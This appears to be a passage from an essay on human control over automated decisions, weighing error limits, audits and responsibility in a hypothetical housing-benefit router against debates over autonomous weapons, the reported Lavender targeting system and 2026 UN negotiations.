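The director will be tempted to raise the error limit from 3% to 4%, because the 90% cutoff would then pass on the same 2,000 files and her staff could handle the workload. The new limit would also allow up to 3,200 errors among the 80,000 unseen cases instead of 2,400. There may be good reasons to accept 4%, but she would have chosen it because the system could meet it. The promised 95% confidence also depends on her setting the limit before the test, since someone who keeps adjusting the limit will eventually get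 a pass. She can choose freely among the cutoffs that passed, even after looking at the data, but if she wants a different limit, she should justify it and test it on new files.

All these guarantees depend on future cases resembling the audited ones. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines what happens when they don't, using requests to an automated assistant, some outside its scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, the precision of the system's old policy fell to 75.3%. Adjusting exactly for the new mix raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then covered only 45.5% of requests.

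A change in the right answers themselves was harder to repair. In tests with a 5% change, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. With a 10% change, the recalibrated system answered nothing. Monitoring was also slow, as 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time. An agency could therefore hold a valid certificate for months after its router stopped meeting the limit.

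*SHIFT-JEV* recommends that developers report the actual error rate and coverage together, because a system that refers every case to a person never exceeds an error limit. If a public agency reported both figures, applicants could see how often the machine is wrong and how likely a person is to review their case.

### Who would approve a change?

Statistics can show whether a router meets a 3% limit, but someone needs the authority to set that limit. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let leaders and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.

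One of his examples is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. But the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leadership had chosen to use it.

Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. The agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that experiments support any human oversight it plans. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. He cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval before using it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of the American procedure in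 which agencies publish a proposed regulation and respond to comments. He also wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm after adoption.

Approving a router at adoption gives a council only limited control over how it operates later. If the council approved the housing system with a 95% cutoff, the director could lower the cutoff to 80% a month later unless the approval also covered changes. Requiring a vote on every change wouldn't work, because a threshold that depends on the queue may move several times a day. In the recession example, the deferral rate doubled without any change for the council to vote on. An engineer can also alter coverage by switching to another loss function, and a vendor can alter it with a software update.

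It would make more sense for the council to approve limits on the results. The council could require that the machine get no more than 3% of unseen cases wrong, that coverage stay between 55% and 65%, and that auditors check 2,000 random files a year. The director could move the threshold within those limits as long as she published each change. If the results went outside those limits for any reason, she would have to return to the council. With the 95% cutoff, the recession would reduce coverage from 60% to 40%, so the council would have to decide whether to pay for more caseworkers or accept more errors.

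A council might take months to decide, so the agency would need a temporary rule. In a benefits office, the rule could let the director refer more cases but not fewer, up to the point where overwork makes caseworkers less accurate. In a system that selects people for fraud investigations, referring more people is itself the harm, so the rule should probably allow only fewer referrals.

Council members could understand a choice between hiring twenty more caseworkers and accepting several hundred more wrong decisions a year, even if they don't follow the statistics. They might well accept the errors to save money, but voters would then know who had made that choice. Green concedes that getting the public properly involved is still an open challenge.

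## Does control over the rule amount to control over each case?

A council that caps the housing system's errors at 3% has some control over how many people it wrongs. If the woman the system refused at a score of 0.07 did qualify, she was one of those people, but it is less clear that anyone controlled what happened to her.

*Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes a parallel dispute among lawyers over whether people must control a weapon system as a whole, its critical functions (selecting and engaging targets) or each attack.

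### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed theory of meaningful human control. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The first condition isn't met when a man's fear of open spaces keeps him indoors while someone in the street needs his help, even if he knows he ought to go. Someone who acts because of brainwashing doesn't meet the second, since the process isn't their own. The paper applies both conditions to people who act through machines.

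Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts. To spell this out, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a person would believe if the facts were different. For the housing agency, the condition comes to this:

- If the applicant qualified, the system would grant the benefit.
- If she did not qualify, the system would refuse it.

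The first statement is false of the woman who scored 0.07, but the theory doesn't require success every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may need to set a threshold for how reliable a system must be to count as tracking for a given purpose. If 97% is enough, the system is under control even though she is among the 3% it fails. Their definition of control therefore also depends on a threshold, and someone has to decide how many people a system may fail before it no longer counts as controlled.

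A high score on a test isn't enough either. One image model told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. The housing model would have a similar flaw if it learned to refuse people who pay their rent in cash, because how they pay has nothing to do with entitlement.

A system can track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, as well as those of the person operating it. A case that no human sees can therefore meet the tracking condition in principle, as long as the system applies the housing law as the legislature intended.

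The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. In one of the paper's examples, nobody meets both requirements: programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

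The housing agency could easily end up in the same position. Its engineers may know that the model is overconfident about the self-employed, while the director, who signs the policy, has never heard of the problem. This is easy to fix, since the engineers only have to tell her and make sure she understands. It is harder to fix if the agency uses a vendor's default threshold that nobody there has examined.

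Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under her control, which is why she is to blame. Likewise, if the director controls the refusals, that doesn't justify them.

### The case for control in advance

People often exercise control without being present. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Lena Trabucco's Just Security summary of three of her articles in International Law Studies, divides control over a weapon among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders decide where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and can stop it, but they tire, trust it too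 readily and struggle to keep up with its speed. Trabucco concludes that in some ways operators have the least control of the three.

In an earlier essay for the Modern War Institute, Trabucco describes an imaginary strike that no person decided on. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that it will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone requests permission to fire. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating, and with one second left the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. A campaign planner had authorised strikes in remote areas, and developers had built the system that acted on that authorisation.

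Her example supports the view that control lies mainly in the rule. Someone decided that the drone could fire if nobody answered, and that default mattered more than anything the operator did in those fifteen seconds. The housing agency has a similar default, because the system's refusal stands unless someone intervenes.

Kate Devitt proposes a way to make such choices more deliberate in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" that authorises a weapon to act in certain future situations. The commander could take time over the directive, even if the situation later unfolded too fast for anyone to think or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention.

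Medical directives do show that a person can settle a particular future event by giving instructions beforehand. But the patient who writes one is deciding about her own body, and she suffers the consequences if she words it badly. A commander's directive puts other people at risk, and so does the housing director's threshold, so the comparison doesn't give the commander or the director the patient's authority.

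Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2026 that binding oneself in advance gives more control than judging each case, so people who misjudge which cases are hard should commit beforehand to defer to AI. The workers who labelled photographs for Fügener and colleagues fit this description, since the results were better when the AI divided up the work.

Suppose a developer wants no dangerous command from a coding agent to run on her computer. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the company's testers refused, so if she insists on deciding each case herself, more dangerous commands will run. It would be odd to say that she gives up control by choosing the classifier, when that choice better achieves what she wants.

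This is a good argument for people who share the aim and bear the harm from errors. It is weaker for the housing agency, where the director binds her caseworkers and the applicants bear most of the harm from wrong refusals. It also depends on equating control with getting the intended result on average. A shopkeeper who hires a good manager may earn more than before but have less control over each sale.

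Some dispute that control can be shared among several people or exercised in advance. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that dividing responsibility among commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers leaves no one accountable, because none of them understands or controls the system well enough to bear legal guilt. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise as too permissive the Dutch position that commanders exercise control while planning an attack. They also doubt that any single formula will suit every weapon and use.

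The tracing condition can help decide between Trabucco and GIGA in a given case. If an investigator can find one person who understood the system, could have changed it and knew she would have to answer for it, it doesn't matter that others also had influence. If the investigator finds ten people who each understood a part, GIGA is right about that system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a commander can control an attack without being close to it in space or time, but they doubt that existing military procedures are enough to prepare her. She would have to understand, among other things, how the weapon behaves in that particular battlespace, whether civilians may be present, whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether her staff could switch the weapon off in time.

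### The case for judging each person

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns defends human review on the grounds of individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. A model trained on past cases can only generalise from them, so Binns argues that individual justice requires human judgement. His argument doesn't depend on people being more accurate.

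Suppose the applicant in undocumented hardship who scored 0.05 left a violent partner and her papers are still in his flat. The model scores her like the many other people whose files lack those papers, most of whom don't qualify. A caseworker could phone her, believe her and decide that the usual demand for documents makes no sense in her case. No threshold can make that exception, because the data doesn't include the reason for it.

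Human decision-makers generalise too. A caseworker who spends five seconds on a file is applying a rule of thumb, which may be worse than the model's. Binns's argument therefore supports giving someone's case real attention, not just putting a person's name on the letter.

It also creates a difficulty for any router. If the agency owes individual justice to everyone, it may not leave 80,000 applicants to a machine, however accurate. If it owes individual justice only to people with unusual circumstances, the router has to find them, and it can't when those circumstances aren't in the file. But the applicant knows her circumstances, so the agency could let her ask for a caseworker before a refusal takes effect. That would serve individual justice without anyone reading all 100,000 files. Some applicants with foreign income might sensibly choose not to ask, since caseworkers get their cases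 wrong more often than the model does.

Another objection is that there may be no right answer for the machine to find. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the tracking condition requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the balance. But the balance doesn't always favour one course of action. Kozlovski argues that this is a problem for tracing as well as tracking.

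Suppose an applicant spends half of each week at her mother's flat, looking after her. The housing law requires that she live in the home she claims for, and there are equally good arguments that she does and that she doesn't. A caseworker who decides the claim makes a choice and can explain it, but the machine's answer probably comes from how a supervisor labelled a few similar files years ago. The supervisor may have had no strong view and no idea that those labels would settle the matter for everyone who came later.

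This shows that a person should make the choice knowingly, but not that a person should make it afresh in each case. The agency could decide once that carers count as living at home, publish that rule and have the engineers relabel the files. All carers would then get the same treatment, which they might prefer to depending on which caseworker they get. But officials would first have to notice the question, and the router may send such files to the machine rather than to a person.

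Some people object to machine decisions whatever the error rate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the view, which the Holy See and others have put forward, that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies. On this view, killing someone on a machine's output fails to respect their dignity, however accurate the weapon is.

Anyone who makes the argument from dignity has to explain why it doesn't also condemn artillery, since a gunner who fires at a map reference never sees the people there. A defender could reply that the gunner or her commander could at least have recognised a reason to hold fire. The argument is weaker for benefits decisions. Few people would feel degraded by a machine that grants them money promptly, and someone who loses a benefit has a claim to be heard, which she can still make after the decision.

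### What did the director know?

When the director set the refusal cutoff at 0.10, she knew nothing about the woman who would score 0.07 and be wrongly refused. What she did know depends on why the refusal was wrong.

Suppose the model's scores were calibrated, so that about seven in every hundred applicants with a score of 0.07 qualified. The director could have known this. Caseworkers would have had to read about 14 such files to find one person who qualified. Her cutoff was set so that one error counted as much as ten reviews, which made 14 too many. She knew roughly how many people would lose out, though not which ones, and she had a reason for accepting it.

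Suppose instead that the model was overconfident, and one in five applicants with that score qualified. The director didn't know this, but she could have found out. If auditors had read 100 of these files, they would have expected seven qualified applicants and found about 20, far too many to be chance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar duty for pilots. Before take-off, a pilot should check, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he doesn't, and the systems later leave him unable to avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missing check. If he did check, but an engineer had left a flaw he could not have found, the responsibility may trace back to the engineer.

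In a third version, the law on overtime pay changed after the director set the cutoff, and the model kept applying the old law with full confidence. She may have had no way to foresee this when she chose the cutoff.

Manuel Vargas showed in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) why such cases are difficult. We blame a drunk driver for a crash, even though he was too drunk to avoid it, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Vargas imagines Jeff, who at fifteen sets out to become a jerk because jerks are popular at his school. Years later, as a manager, he lays off his staff with needless cruelty. It seems right to blame him, but a fifteen-year-old could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. If people are responsible only for consequences they could have foreseen when they made a choice, an early choice may not be enough to make them responsible for what they do later.

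John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Jeff didn't have to foresee those layoffs. It was enough that he could foresee treating some people badly as a result of becoming a jerk. If that is right, the director is responsible in the first version, because she could foresee wrongly refusing some people with low scores. She is also responsible in the second, because anyone can foresee that an unaudited model might be overconfident. The overtime case is harder. She could have foreseen that something would change, but if that were enough, she would be responsible for almost anything that later went wrong.

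Unlike Jeff, who made his choice once, the director keeps her threshold in force by leaving it in place, and she could change it on any day. Her responsibility therefore depends on what she could have known when the system refused the woman, as well as when she set the cutoff. If the new law had been in force for six months and nobody had checked a sample of unseen cases, she has little excuse. If it had come into force the day before, perhaps nobody is to blame. This means an agency that audits regularly takes on more responsibility for its unseen cases, because it knows more about them.

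Kozlovski distinguishes three senses of responsibility, which help to show what the director owes the woman. A person is accountable for an action if she deserves blame or praise for it, and answerable if she is in a position to explain or justify it. The action is attributable to her if it reflects her own values. Kozlovski discusses Baum and colleagues' case of Herbert, a manager who rejects a job applicant because an accredited system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it isn't. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't accountable for the discrimination, because he lacked the knowledge that blame requires.

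In the first version of the housing case, the director can explain why she chose 0.10, and the choice reflects how much she thinks a wrong refusal matters. She is responsible for the policy in all three senses. But if the woman asks why her score was 0.07 and not 0.12, the director may not know, and if the model is opaque, the engineers may not know either. The director can then answer for the rule even though nobody can fully explain the refusal.

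### One applicant and 2,400

The difference between controlling a rule and controlling a case is clearest when the agency changes its model. Suppose engineers offer the director two models that would settle the same 80,000 cases, each with 2,400 errors spread in the same way across every group she has recorded. If the models' errors are unrelated, only about 72 people would suffer a mistake under both. By choosing one model, she spares about 2,330 people a mistake and imposes one on about 2,330 others. Real models would share more of their errors, but her choice would still determine who suffers the errors they don't share.

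The director knows nothing that gives her a reason to prefer one model over another. Her choice changes what happens to thousands of people, but it isn't based on anything about them. She controls the distribution of outcomes, because she can change how many people the system wrongs, and what kinds of people, for reasons she could give. But she doesn't control each outcome, since that would require someone to be able to change what happens to a particular applicant for a reason that concerns that applicant.

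The director could have prevented the woman's refusal by lowering the cutoff, which would also have sent caseworkers the files of everyone with a similar score. The director therefore had a strong causal influence, but over a group. At most, the director could have had a reason to help people with scores like the woman's.

So control over the rule is not the same as control over each case, even when the rule determines every case. The director may still have enough control for the agency to use the system and take responsibility for what it does. The ways her control failed in these examples suggest what would be enough.

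Someone must have measured the error rate recently, on a random sample and separately for each group that matters. Otherwise the director only thinks she knows the error rate she is choosing. Whoever knows the rate must also have the power to change the rule and accept that she will have to answer for it, or the agency will repeat the mistake of the programmers and commanders.

People the system fails need a way to bring their reasons to a human who can act on them. This makes up for the system's inability to consider some reasons, and it restores some control over the individual case, though only for those who use it. It works only if the harm can be postponed or reversed. It can't help a person who has already died, for example, but it can help someone whose benefit was withheld, because the agency can pay it late with compensation.

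Finally, the agency should be able to justify the rule to someone it fails. It could tell an applicant with foreign income that a caseworker would have been more likely to get her case wrong. It could tell the woman who scored 0.07 that finding each person in her position would take 14 reviews, though she might reply that losing her home is worse than the extra work. If officials agreed that a wrong refusal is as bad as fifty reviews, they could not justify the rule to her.

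The housing agency could meet most of these conditions with a yearly audit and a director who reads it. It does worst at giving people a way to reach a human, because most people who are wrongly refused don't appeal. Offering them a caseworker before a refusal takes effect would probably help more than a small change to the cutoff.

The agency could also stop the machine from refusing anyone, as Canada's immigration department does with its visa models. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest something similar for self-driving cars. If the cars can't deal safely with cyclists, a city can keep them under control by giving them a separate lane. Limiting the machine to grants would likewise keep it away from the decisions that depend most on reasons it can't detect. The agency would need more caseworkers, and it would still pay some people who don't qualify.

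### Lavender

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on an Israeli military system called Lavender. According to the six intelligence officers he cited, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The scores selected people for scrutiny, since a high score brought a person to an officer's attention as a possible target.

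The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) summarises reports that officers often spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a strike, that the system had an error rate of about 10%, and that the rules allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking target. Abraham's sources said the officers mainly used the twenty seconds to check that the target was male. The army had estimated the 10% error rate by checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand, and then approved wide use of the lists.

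The Israeli military denies much of this. It says it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it is lawful. If that is accurate, people decided each case with the help of a database. Logs of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would help show which account is right.

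If the officers' account is right, almost nobody who died in these strikes was an unseen case in the strict sense, because a person approved each target. But someone who approves a name in twenty seconds, checking little more than the target's sex, isn't judging the case. Any meaningful control would have to come from the people who chose the threshold and accepted the error rate. The reported practice can therefore be tested against the same conditions as the housing agency:

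| Condition | Housing agency with yearly audits | Lavender, as the officers described it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has measured the errors | Yes, on random unseen cases | Partly: the sample tested membership, not who else would die |
| One person knows the rate, can change the rule and answers for it | Yes, if the director reads the audit | Unclear from the reports |
| The affected person can reach a human | Only by appeal | No |
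| Someone can undo the harm | Usually | No |
| The agency could justify the rule to a person it fails | Arguable | Very hard to see how |

The army measured errors much as a careful agency would measure a router's. It drew a random sample, had people check it and accepted the error rate they found. One officer told Abraham that mistakes were handled statistically. If all 37,000 names had the same error rate as the sample, about 3,700 were wrong. The commanders would have known that figure without knowing which names were wrong.

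This control was incomplete even over a distribution, because the 10% error rate covers only whether the machine had identified a militant. In 100 strikes on low-ranking targets at the reported ceiling for bystander deaths, about 10 would hit the wrong person and up to 2,000 bystanders could die. These figures describe what the rules allowed, not how many people died. A commander who tracked only the error rate would have missed most of the deaths the policy permitted. The bystanders also had no score or file, so none of them was a case for anyone to review.

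The army reportedly changed the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Sources told Abraham that the number of targets depended on where that threshold was set, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. An error rate measured under one definition is weak evidence of the error rate in a list produced under another.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain the short reviews. At twenty seconds per name, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Sixty officers, a modest number for a modern army, could spend twenty minutes on each name and finish in the same five weeks. Longer reviews would have helped only if the files contained information that could reveal a mistake and officers felt free to reject a name. Still, spending so little time was a policy choice that someone above the officers made or allowed.

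Control by rule may still be possible for some weapons. Trabucco notes that much of the sea and some deserts are empty of civilians, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that some defensive systems might be both fully autonomous and under meaningful control. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship targets objects, so few facts about individual people bear on whether it should fire. Such systems can still fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how, in the Falklands War, a British ship's defence system classified an incoming Argentine Exocet as friendly because allies used the same type of missile. Operators can test for that kind of error in advance, but a commander in Gaza could not have learned from any test who would be at home that night.

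### Where governments stand

The United States prefers not to require human control as such. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It therefore allows people to exercise the required judgement before activation, without ever seeing the target.

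American officials have defended this flexibility in the UN talks. In March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute. It argued that a fixed standard couldn't suit every weapon and mission, that the law of war already requires human judgement where it matters, and that commanders and operators remain accountable. The institute's authors think Gaza casts doubt on this position, because flexible judgement can become a formality when a machine produces targets faster than people can examine them.

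In a monograph from the US Army War College Press, Deveraux (2026) recommends that the department define appropriate human judgement for the whole process of an attack, rather than continue to concentrate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. This would bring the American position closer to Trabucco's and would at least oblige the military to identify who exercises judgement and when. Without such a definition, almost any amount of planning could count as appropriate judgement.

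The directive may already be changing. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch from China's Xinhua news agency based on Washington Post reporting. The government had not published a new version by late September.

More than 70 states supported a binding standard at the March session. Many of them wanted "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over a weapon from design to use. That wording could cover both the rule and the individual attack, depending on how a court or a military lawyer interpreted "context-appropriate".

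A draft from the talks had gone further and would have required people to review targets selected by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), also citing the Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of that requirement in September. According to Xinhua, the two countries also had negotiators delete demands that such systems work predictably and reliably. Those demands concern control over the rule, so the deletions weakened control over both the rule and individual cases. This makes it harder to defend the deletions as a choice of good rules over slow human approvals.

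According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted text fell short of the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a binding instrument, reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states supported one by the middle of the November conference.

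The conference works by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough. Løvold (2026) describes the final night from a treaty advocate's point of view in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

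ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states now have until 2028 to work out a possible accord. They haven't settled whether it will be binding. A requirement that a person examine each target could return in those talks, but any country can block it.
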